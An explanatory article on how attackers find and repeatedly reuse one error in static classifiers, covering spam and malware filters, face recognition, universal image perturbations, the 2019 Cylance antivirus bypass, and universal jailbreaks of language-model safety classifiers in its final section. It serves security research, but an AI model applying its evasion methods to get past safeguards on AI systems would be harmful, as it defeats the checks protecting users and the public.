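# Repeated exploitation of a single discovered weakness in static classifiers

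## Static classifiers and the assumption that inputs are independent

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. An email filter marks messages as spam or not spam, a malware detector marks files as dangerous or safe, and an image classifier might choose among ten or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers in use are static, meaning that the rule they use to choose an answer stays the same after release until someone replaces the program. Some classifiers make random choices, but they are still static if the probability of each answer to a given input never changes.

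An attacker who finds one input that a static classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly, a weakness that average accuracy does not reveal. A spam filter may misclassify only one message in ten thousand, but a spammer who finds that message can send it to everybody. This repeated exploitation of one failure differs from the attacks that most researchers have studied, in which the attacker works out a separate trick for each input. Researchers described it as a distinct problem in 2018, mostly with image classifiers in mind.

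A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless input and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. One error is usually worse than the other. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that losing an important email to the spam folder is worse than seeing one unwanted advertisement, and that designers of spam filters already allow for this. Attackers who repeat a failure usually want false negatives. The defender cannot eliminate these by tightening the filter, because the false positives would soon drive users away.

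### Why developers freeze a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides predictive machine learning into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, developers give an algorithm many correctly labelled examples, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce its errors. The developers then try the model on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. If the score is good enough, they fix the parameters and use the model on new inputs.

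In *A Research Agenda*, the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow (2019) gives a practical reason for keeping a classifier fixed after training, which is that training updates are unreliable and can often ruin a model. Developers can examine a finished model closely and satisfy themselves that its predictions are sound, but when he wrote, they could not verify in advance that a training procedure would keep producing sound updates indefinitely.

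Practice has changed little since. *SoftModel* (2026) reports that neural models are almost always trained and then kept fixed in use, and *Position* (2026) reports the same of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. Both papers object that a frozen model cannot learn from its own experience. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds a bureaucratic reason why the practice persists. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to break it, integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. These all refer to one exact set of parameters, so if the operator changes the parameters, they no longer describe the model in use.

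### What a test score assumes

A classifier's test score predicts its performance in service only if the inputs it receives there are drawn independently of one another and from the same distribution as the test set. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed".

For a spam filter, "identically distributed" means that next month's mail comes from the same mix as the mail in the training and test sets, with about the same share of newsletters, invoices and lottery scams, in about the same wording. "Independent" means that each message arrives without regard to the others, so nobody picks Tuesday's messages based on what the filter did with Monday's. When both conditions hold, a filter with a 1% error rate on the test set will misclassify about one message in a hundred in service, and its mistakes will fall on unrelated messages.

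Spammers have no reason to keep their messages independent or identically distributed. A spammer who misspells the words that usually give spam away is sending mail of a kind that was rare in the training set, which breaks the assumption of identical distribution. Another might send fifty ordinary advertisements to a test account, see which one reaches the inbox, and mail that one to a million people. Each of the fifty could have come from the training set, but the messages are correlated, not independent, because the spammer chose the later ones based on how the filter treated the earlier ones.

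### Per-input attacks and the usual robustness test

Research on attacks has mostly concerned the assumption that inputs are identically distributed, rather than the assumption that they are independent. According to Vassilev and colleagues, two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, independently found in 2013 that they could compute small changes to an input that made a model misclassify it. The altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. In this kind of attack, called a per-input attack, the attacker receives an input he did not choose, such as a photograph of a dog, and looks for a change that will make the model misclassify that photograph.

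The search is an optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and $y$ its correct label. Let $\eta$ be the alteration, and let $L$ be the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\eta} \; L(x+\eta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount $\epsilon$, so that the picture still plainly shows a dog. Exact solutions cannot generally be found, so attackers use approximate ones.

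Running this search directly requires access to the model's internals. A white-box attacker has that access through a full copy of the classifier. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's answers to the inputs he submits. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to assess a system's worst-case performance. The distinction also matters for repetition, since a white-box attacker can find a failure on his own copy before he approaches the deployed classifier.

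The usual robustness test puts the per-input attack inside an average. The tester draws an image at random from the test set, lets the attack alter it within the limit, records whether the model now errs, and repeats this over the whole set. In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier and $\eta^*$ for the alteration that the attack found, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\eta^*) \neq y\}\big],$$

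the expected share of randomly drawn images that the attack turns into errors. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers that proposed defences under more or less these rules. They also warned that a weak search flatters the defence, and that later work had shown 18 defences to be less robust than first reported.

Researchers have since standardised the attack, but the rules are the same. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took all 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The most robust model correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones.

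Suppose this model is used for security. An attacker given a random image will fail about three times in four, but one who can choose the image will pick from the other quarter and succeed. The robustness test doesn't cover the second attacker, because the tester draws the starting points at random and independently of each other. The attack used in the test shifts the distribution of inputs, which breaks the "identical" half of the assumption, but the inputs are still independent. Goodfellow calls such measures "expectimax" because they take an expectation over starting points and a maximum only over the alterations made to each. The score is therefore not a true worst case, however strong the attack used in the test.

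The same model gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, while the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison gets 0.5% wrong. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but when Bunzel matched models by architecture, the robust ones on this task were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images on average. Training against per-input attacks thus tends to leave more unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong and an attacker can find.

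### Where repetition pays

The simplest attack on the independence assumption is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, then resubmits that input. The attack requires no mathematics or image alteration, but it does require a setting where attempts take little effort and any one of many possible errors would serve the attacker's purpose.

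Goodfellow illustrates this with a guarded entrance where a face recognition system checks visitors against a list. An intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool the system, and can test each pair only by walking up to the guard, risks arrest at every attempt. The average success rate over people and glasses is useful here, because a low rate deters attempts. But if the system is on sale, intruders can buy one, test it in private until they find a person and a pair of glasses that reliably fool it, and visit the entrance once. There is no guard to deter someone testing a detector of fake images. A propagandist can upload candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector flags, and spread one that passes, using the detector's approval as further evidence that it is real. A detector that is right 99% of the time on random images could do badly against him.

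Spam fits this pattern closely. For a spammer, any message that carries the advertisement will usually do. Gilmer and colleagues credit security research by Marco Barreno and others, published years before the work on images, with distinguishing the spammer who wants to get any content through from the one who must deliver a particular message. Only the second resembles the attacker in the standard robustness test.

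Malware authors have similar freedom. They control the entire file and need only keep it working, and they can send a version that passes the detector to many victims. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical malware detectors knowing that a motivated attacker can fool them, and use them where few attackers have reason to try, for example against known malware used by unsophisticated attackers. Real attackers also seem to need little optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

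Filters on large language models are the newest case. Developers add safeguards to keep these models from helping with harmful tasks, including classifiers that screen users' prompts and the models' answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards. Vassilev and colleagues mention one in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers even though it refuses the word in plain English. A jailbreak is text, or a recipe for text, so whoever finds one can save it, reuse it and share it.

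### How the problem emerged, and a disagreement

The idea developed over about a year in four papers, all of which Goodfellow contributed to. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the write-up of a June 2018 talk, Goodfellow (2018) discussed the two broken assumptions together. Attackers can use unusual inputs, and they can also repeatedly send a single input that the model gets wrong. At the time, his list of preferred qualities for a secure model included randomness that keeps it from making the same mistake on the same input every time.

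A month later Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, checked published defences against the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed failed, because each reported some errors on ordinary test data. Many had raised that error rate, which made the attack easier. The group therefore advised researchers to assume that a defence which increases ordinary errors makes a system less secure, and to work on shrinking the range of inputs on which a classifier errs.

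Goodfellow dissented in a signed subsection of the same paper. He wrote that the volume of input space that errors occupy is usually irrelevant, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, common to many models and highly repeatable. His counterexample was the fast gradient sign method, which alters an input in one step. The inputs it produces have zero volume in the input space, yet most undefended models misclassify them with very high probability.

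*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest in which one confident mistake would break a defence, however accurate it was on average. Defenders would submit a model that tells birds from bicycles. Attackers, with full white-box access, could submit any image, provided that human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. The first defence to last 90 days would win the main prize. Models could abstain, or decline to classify an image, but they had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of clean images, so that nobody could win by abstaining on everything. If attackers can repeat whatever they find, this is the right way to score defences, because a single failure is enough for them to exploit again and again.

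The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. By April 2020, according to the project's notes, the organisers were checking a submission said to have solved the warm-up and were preparing the main contest. The project's entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, still carried those notes in October 2024 and dated the last code change to September 2020.

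Goodfellow's 2019 paper developed the dissent into a research programme. He argued that reducing errors does not defend against an attacker who repeats them, because at any error rate above zero the attacker's success rate approaches 100% if the classifier stays in service long enough. He called any fixed model a "sitting duck". He now held that randomness with fixed odds would not protect a model either, and that abstention would do so only if it removed every error. He supported the argument with toy calculations but no experiments.

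The two sides disagree about how much protection a lower error rate gives. It makes the first failure harder to find, and at the guarded entrance, where each attempt is dangerous for the attacker, that may be enough protection. But it does not limit the damage once the attacker has found a failure, and on this point Goodfellow's argument is stronger. A result that Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite supports him. On one synthetic dataset, a powerful adversary could reliably find errors in models that erred on fewer than one ordinary input in a hundred million. Goodfellow's summary of their position is slightly unfair, however. They also recommend protections outside the classifier, such as letting users flag what it missed or banning an account after its first prohibited upload, and they note that a defender who can respond to attacks already under way has a large advantage over one who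 must anticipate them all. Goodfellow proposed a dynamic classifier, whose decision rule keeps changing during deployment, though he doubted that this would be sufficient without limits on access and some form of abstention.

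## How one mistake becomes an unlimited number

Goodfellow used a few lines of arithmetic about the test set attack to argue that repetition drives the attacker's success rate towards 100%. He took the simplest case, in which one attacker with a fixed number of queries faces a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

The attacker tries ordinary inputs, chosen independently of one another, until he sees the classifier get one wrong, then repeats that input for the rest of his queries.

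Gilmer and colleagues found people searching for a classifier's mistakes for fun. The smartphone app Not Hotdog classifies photographs as showing a hot dog or not, and it is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. Its users shared pictures on Twitter that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Presumably few of these users knew any machine learning.

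### The arithmetic of the attack

Let $r$ be the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let $E$ be the average number of queries up to and including the first error. The attacker always spends one query, and with probability $1-r$ the answer is correct and he is back where he started. So

$$E = 1 + (1-r)E, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad E = \frac{1}{r}.$$

Goodfellow then subtracts the search from the total. If the attacker has $m$ queries and spends about $1/r$ of them searching, the rest are all errors, and the error rate under attack is

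$$\tilde r \approx \frac{m - \frac{1}{r}}{m} = 1 - \frac{1}{rm}.$$

His example is a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, attacked with 10,000 queries, the number of pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. The attacker needs 50 queries on average to find a mistake and then causes 9,950 more, for a total error rate of 99.51% if the fiftieth query counts as an error. The same classifier would make about 200 mistakes on 10,000 ordinary pictures. For any $r$ above zero, the term $1/(rm)$ approaches zero as $m$ grows, so the error rate under attack approaches 100%.

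The formula treats every search as if it lasted exactly the average time. Goodfellow does not work out the exact expectation, but it takes only one more step. Query number $j$ produces an error unless the classifier has answered all of the first $j$ ordinary inputs correctly, so its chance of being an error is $1-(1-r)^j$. Adding these chances over all $m$ queries gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{errors}] = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-r)^j\big] = m - \frac{(1-r)\big(1-(1-r)^m\big)}{r}.$$

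For $r = 0.02$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the term $(1-r)^m$ is practically zero, and the result is $10{,}000 - 49 = 9{,}951$ errors, or 99.51%. The approximation is good when the attacker has several times more queries than the average search takes.

The formula fails when $r$ is close to $1/m$ or below it, which is where Goodfellow uses it. He estimates that holding the attacker to a 5% error rate over 10,000 queries would require an $r$ of roughly $10^{-4}$. At that $r$, the average search takes 10,000 queries, so the formula leaves almost none for repeating the mistake. But search lengths vary widely. About 63% of attackers would find a mistake before their queries ran out, many of them early on, and would spend the rest repeating it. Calculated exactly, the expected error rate is about 37%. Holding it to 5% requires an $r$ of about $10^{-5}$, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure.

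| Error rate $r$ | Average search ($1/r$) | Chance of finding an error in 10,000 queries | Error rate under attack, approximate formula | Error rate under attack, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | nearly 100% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 90.00% | 90.01% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 63% | 0% | 36.8% |
| 0.005% | 20,000 | 39% | −100% | 21.3% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 9.5% | −900% | 4.8% |

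The negative percentages are meaningless. When $rm$ is small, a better rule of thumb is $\tilde r \approx rm/2$, because the attacker has a probability of about $rm$ of finding a mistake and, if he does, finds it about halfway through on average. The 4.8% in the bottom row is an average over very different outcomes, because nine attackers in ten get no errors and the tenth gets about 5,000.

The correction strengthens Goodfellow's argument, since an error rate of $10^{-5}$ is harder to achieve than $10^{-4}$. He thought it reasonable to believe that for many tasks the Bayes error rate, the lowest any classifier could reach given that some inputs are ambiguous, is well above $10^{-4}$, so no deterministic classifier for those tasks could be reasonably secure. Ambiguity supports this conclusion only weakly, however, because an attacker gains little from a picture whose contents people dispute.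 He needs clear mistakes, which a classifier could in principle avoid but which are still common in practice. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has an error rate of 0.5%, 500 times the level that would hold this attacker to 5%.

### Why adversarial training does not help

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while training it. At each step, the algorithm looks for the alteration of a training image that most increases the model's error within the permitted limit, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered image. This makes per-input attacks harder. It does not prevent an attacker from exploiting the same mistake repeatedly, because the finished model is still a fixed rule that gets some ordinary inputs wrong, and the attacker needs only one of them.

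Making a model robust usually gives an attacker more errors to choose from, although Goodfellow noted in 2018 that some defences had improved accuracy on ordinary test data. By Bunzel's figures, an attacker on CIFAR-10 would need 200 queries on average to find an error in the best ordinary model, but only 16 in the most robust one. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the best ordinary model gets 9% of pictures wrong and the most robust one 21.2%, so the average falls from 11 queries to 5. Robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture, though a few were more accurate, by at most 0.4 points.

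In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained the same small network twice on CIFAR-10, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. They counted how many queries two standard per-input attacks needed to make each version misclassify a given picture. The PGD attack uses the model's internals, while the Square attack uses only its outputs. They did not run the test set attack, but their results allow a direct comparison with it. The last column below follows from the two networks' error rates on unaltered pictures, 6.9% and 17.4%.

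| Training | PGD, average queries | Square attack, average queries | Test set attack, expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 63 | 14 |
| Adversarial | 21 | 72 | 6 |

Adversarial training protected any given picture, especially against an attacker with full access to the model, but it also more than halved the work for an attacker who would accept any misclassified picture. That attacker needs only the model's answers, not the confidence scores that the Square attack relies on.

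Attackers can also combine the methods by altering each ordinary input before they submit it, which raises the share of errors and shortens the search. Adversarial training helps against this only if it prepared the model for that kind of alteration. Gilmer and colleagues tried a different kind on the most robust handwritten-digit classifier then known, which nobody had broken within its stated limits. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, leaving it legible, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

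The robust model's additional errors on ordinary images matter little to the defender if queries carry no risk or expense for the attacker. Over 10,000 such queries, the attacker would get an error rate of 99.90% from the ordinary ImageNet model and 99.96% from the robust one. If each failed query carries a risk, however, the difference between 11 tries for the ordinary model and 5 for the robust one is substantial.

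### Why a certificate does not help either

Certified robustness replaces testing with proof. A certificate for a given input is a distance, and the proof guarantees that no alteration smaller than that distance can change the classifier's answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks that yield such a certificate with every prediction. The network gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest. Its designers also fix an upper limit $L$, the Lipschitz constant, on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, the answer cannot change until the input has moved a distance of

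$$\frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}},$$

where distance means the ordinary straight-line distance between two images written as lists of pixel values. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, for example, the certified distance is about 0.35.

The correct label does not appear in this formula. As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. An attacker who finds a confident error therefore has a proof that slight noise in transmission will not spoil it, and he can vary each copy a little without losing the effect. Certifying correctness would require the model to have access to the right answer when predicting, and Brau and colleagues say that no current method comes close to that.

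The usual score for certified models is the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies out to a chosen distance. This is again an average over independently chosen inputs, so it has the same limitation as the ordinary robustness test. Certified models also tend to make many ordinary errors on harder tasks. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes poor performance on large datasets such as ImageNet as the main criticism of the Lipschitz approach. It reports that scaling the networks up to billions of parameters produced gains of 3% and 8% over earlier work, depending on the certified distance.

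Certificates are still useful because they rule out attacks that slightly alter an input the model classifies correctly and certifies. An attacker therefore has to find an existing mistake or make a larger change. But current image models make enough errors that existing mistakes are easy to find.

### When only one wrong answer will do

Any wrong answer has served the attacker so far, but a targeted attack requires a particular one, such as "airplane" for a photograph of a dog. Goodfellow roughly adjusts for this by dividing the error rate $r$ by the number of classes $k$, which lengthens the average search from $1/r$ to $k/r$ queries. For his CIFAR-10 classifier, with ten classes and an error rate of 2%, the search takes 500 queries instead of 50. An attacker with 10,000 queries still gets the error he wants on about 95% of them. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and the best ordinary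 model's error rate of 9%, the search would take about 11,000 queries, which is slow but possible.

The attack fails in speech recognition. The model outputs a whole sentence, so each possible sentence counts as a class, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences. Submitting ordinary recordings and waiting for the model to output a chosen sentence will not work, so an attacker who wants a voice assistant to carry out a specific command has to construct the recording, as in a per-input attack.

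Dividing by $k$ assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong answers, which they usually aren't. A model that misclassifies a photograph of a wolf is more likely to answer "husky" than "teapot", so an attacker who needs "husky" can submit photographs of wolves and finish far sooner than the formula predicts, while one who needs "teapot" may wait much longer.

For filters with two classes, the adjustment is misleading in the other direction. A spammer wants spam to be classified as legitimate mail. He sends only spam, and the filter can misclassify it in only one way, so the rate that matters to him is the share of spam that gets through, not the overall error rate or half of it. Suppose a filter blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail and lets through 5% of spam. If half of all mail is spam, the overall error rate is about 2.6%, which would imply a search of 39 messages, but the spammer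 needs only 20. Designers of spam filters deliberately accept more false negatives to avoid false positives, so an overall error rate will often understate the attacker's chances.

Whether an attack counts as targeted can depend on how the operator uses the classifier's answer. In one of Gilmer and colleagues' scenarios, a camera system checks for people banned from an area, and a group of them wants to get any one of its members inside. The system fails if it misidentifies a banned person as anyone not on the list, so nearly any misidentification lets that person in. At an entrance that admits only people on a list, the system must mistake an intruder for one of them. If the list holds 50 of the 1,000 people the system can recognise, and mistakes are spread evenly across those 1,000, only one mistake in twenty lets the intruder in.

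### What a failed try costs

The formulas count queries as though they were free. Goodfellow's two cases, the guarded entrance and the detector of fake images, differ mainly in what happens to the attacker after a failed try, and a small extension of the arithmetic puts them on one scale. Let $p$ be the chance that a failed try ends the attack, for instance because a guard arrests the intruder. Each try succeeds with probability $r$, ends in arrest with probability $(1-r)p$, and otherwise leaves him free to try again. His chance of succeeding before he is caught is

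$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)p}.$$

Let $r$ be 1%. If every failure leads to arrest, his chance of getting in is also 1%, and the classifier's average accuracy is what the defender should care about. If one failure in ten leads to arrest, his chance is 9%, and if one in a hundred does, it is 50%. If no failure leads to arrest, he is certain to succeed eventually, however low $r$ is. A better classifier therefore helps the defender most where failed attempts are risky for the attacker.

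Once a propagandist finds a fake image that the detector accepts, reusing it takes no further effort, and finding one should get easier over time. Goodfellow argues that, with enough data and computing power, generators would eventually produce fakes so close to real images that a detector judging the content alone could do no better than guess. The propagandist would then need an average of two uploads to find a fake that passes.

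Most services fall between the two. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose to measure an attack by the cost

$$Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the classifier identifies as bad. On a social media site the basic cost $c_0$ of uploading a picture is tiny, while flagged uploads can cost the attacker his account. According to the policy they cite, Meta stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. They estimate that one account can send a thousand to ten thousand times as many unflagged pictures as flagged ones. Per-input attackers can exploit this gap by approaching the classifier's boundary from the harmless side, so that few of their queries look bad.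 *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any ratio between the two costs.

The test set attacker cannot limit his flagged uploads in this way, because he submits harmful pictures and the classifier flags every one that it gets right. At an error rate of $r$, he should expect $(1-r)/r$ flagged uploads before his first success. At seven violations per account, he uses up 7 accounts if the error rate is 2%, about 29 if it is 0.5%, and about 1,430 if it is $10^{-4}$. On the same basis, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that evading a commercial detector of sexual images takes about 12 accounts with their most careful method. But that disguises a single picture, and a per-input attacker has to use more accounts for the next one. The test set attacker searches once and can reuse what he finds, so even a few dozen accounts may be worth using up if the picture serves his purpose many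 times.

Eykholt and colleagues think that researchers too readily assume attackers can keep trying without consequence. They point out that a login page locks an account after a few wrong passwords, and that the operator of a classifier could similarly watch for suspicious behaviour. This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but their own survey of real incidents shows operators failing to do this. In 2018 two fraudsters defeated a Chinese face recognition system used in tax administration. They turned high-definition photographs of real people into lifelike moving images and fed these into the app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Like the attack at the guarded entrance, this was a targeted attack on face recognition, but brute force worked here because nobody was watching and the app appears to have allowed unlimited attempts.

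*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) notes that repeating one confirmed input guarantees false negatives, but that a defender can easily stop this by blocking the input. A classifier updated in this way is no longer static. The defender also has to know about the input before he can block it, and because a false negative raises no alarm, he usually has to wait for a complaint or a manual check. In the formulas, $m$ then stands for the number of queries the attacker gets before the defender reacts. If a filter has a 2% error rate and its defender reacts after 1,000 messages, about 95% of those messages will already have been errors.

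### Searching on a private copy

All of these costs arise during the search, so an attacker can avoid them by searching on his own copy of the classifier. A copy also removes the protection that a very low error rate gave in the table above. At an $r$ of $10^{-5}$, an attacker limited to 10,000 live queries could expect errors on only about 5% of them. With a copy, he can test 300,000 inputs in private and have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If he finds one, he can repeat it, and the deployed classifier will be wrong on every query he sends. He needs to know the right answer for each input to recognise a mistake, but a spammer testing his own advertisements already knows that they are spam.

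Some attackers can buy a copy of the classifier, and others may get one through the owner's carelessness. Eykholt and colleagues report that security researchers found source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a company that supplies face recognition to police forces, on a misconfigured server. Anyone else who found the code and credentials could have downloaded information about the models and prepared attacks in private.

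A low error rate can still offer some protection when a face recognition system controls an entrance. An intruder may find a mistake by testing his own copy of the system, but that mistake applies to a particular face, and the person with that face has to come to the door. If one person in a thousand can fool the system by wearing the right glasses, the organisation behind the intrusion must find such a person who can also carry out the mission, and persuade him to go. Goodfellow regards this as a mitigating factor but not a complete defence. Spammers and propagandists do not have this difficulty, because they can send the same file they tested.

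## How one weakness carries over to other inputs and other copies

An attacker can reuse a failure in four ways. He can send the same input again, as in the test set attack. He can add the same modification to many inputs. He can use the same technique for many goals, such as getting forbidden answers to a series of questions. He can also use a failure he found in one classifier against others. Blocking the exact input stops only the test set attack, so failures he can reuse in the other ways are more useful to him and harder to repair.

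### One change that works on most images

A per-input attacker does a fresh calculation for every picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one calculation can serve for most pictures. They looked for a single faint pattern $v$ that changes a classifier's answer when the attacker adds it to almost any photograph:

$$\lVert v \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \Pr_{x}\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

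The limit $\epsilon$ works as in a per-input attack, and the pattern must change the classifier's answer on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. The fooling rate is the fraction of images whose answer changes, so it includes some that the classifier had already got wrong.

The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current pattern already changes the classifier's answer for a photograph, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would change the answer, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result to stay within the limit. It keeps going through the set until the fooling rate is high enough.

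"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" calculated patterns for six image networks from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10 steps on the 255-step scale. On 50,000 other photographs, the patterns fooled the networks 77.8% to 93.7% of the time. Even 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes, gave a pattern that fooled one network on more than 30% of new pictures. At rates like 93.7%, the first try usually works, so the attacker needs almost none of the search that takes $1/r$ queries in the test set attack. The attacker can also send a different picture every time, so a list of known bad inputs will not catch him.

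A single pattern can change a network's answer on many different photographs because the network's decision boundary, where its answer changes, runs in similar directions near them. Adding the same pattern can therefore move most of the photographs across the boundary. The network assigned most of the altered pictures to a few "dominant" classes, which the researchers suspected occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

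Retraining helped only a little. The researchers gave one network five more passes through its training data, with patterns from a pool of ten added to about half the images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before retraining. Attackers also have many patterns to choose from, since going through the same photographs in a different order produced a quite different pattern that also worked.

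Later researchers made the attack easier to carry out. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes one method that needs only a few images and another that needs no data. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) covers an attacker who sees only the classifier's predicted labels. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey devoted to these attacks, divides the methods into those that use data and those that do not. The six networks in the original experiment are about a decade old, so the percentages are historical results.

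### The Cylance malware detector

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published a modification that hid most malware from CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers took apart their own copy of the product. It turned each program file into about 7,000 features and combined these into a score from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the safest. Many of the features recorded only whether the file contained particular pieces of text.

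An attacker can easily manipulate such features. Removing parts of a malicious program may break it, but adding text that the program never uses leaves it working. The researchers found a harmless program whose text the model strongly associated with safety, and added the same selection of that text to each malicious file without having to adapt it. In their earlier experience, each malicious program had always taken time and expertise to get past a particular antivirus product.

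The modification worked on all ten programs in a list of the most common malware for May 2019. The researchers then tried it on 384 more malicious files. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gives a success rate of over 83%, which Skylight Cyber raised to 88.54% (340 files) by adding the text more than once.

BlackBerry (2019), the vendor, replied three days after the disclosure. It denied that this was a universal bypass and said that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, reports that the bypass worked 50% of the time in the vendor's internal tests, against about 85% reported by the researchers. It adds that an attack would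 take little effort at either rate. This is right, since at 50% an attacker needs two malicious files on average to get one through. The researchers had also run some of the modified programs on machines protected by the full product, which stopped none of them.

To fix the weakness, BlackBerry added checks for tampering to the part of the product that reads files, adjusted the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It also described its models as "living models" that need periodic retraining. Skylight Cyber had criticised the industry for promising static models that would last for years without updates.

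The evidence on the repair is mixed. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the testing company SE Labs, working at the vendor's request, altered common malware using the published technique, other known techniques and some likely variations, and the updated product detected every sample. This is a weaker test than letting someone reverse-engineer the new version and look for a new bypass. A day after BlackBerry's announcement, Skylight Cyber reported that the modification still worked on the home edition. CERT Coordination Center expected that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room for tampering, although it inferred this from other kinds of neural network and knew of no public evidence about program files.

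### One jailbreak for many requests

Tricking a language model into one forbidden answer yields only that answer, but a serious harmful project may need dozens. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, which they define as techniques that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of requests in a domain and produce detailed answers. They are most worried about people without scientific training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such people need help with many steps and cannot check the answers, so an occasional success is of little use to them.

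The group works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To train its classifiers, the developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and have a language model generate examples of each. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype by trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and offered prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which made it too strict for a commercial product.

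A low average success rate for jailbreak attempts doesn't rule out a single jailbreak that works on many inputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first-generation classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses, still found one universal jailbreak.

The same problem affects current safety scores. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A rate of 1.4% could mean that each attack prompt works on about one request in seventy, or that one prompt in seventy works on every request. In the second case, an attacker who finds the right prompt can reuse it to get all the answers he wants,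 rather than getting them one at a time.

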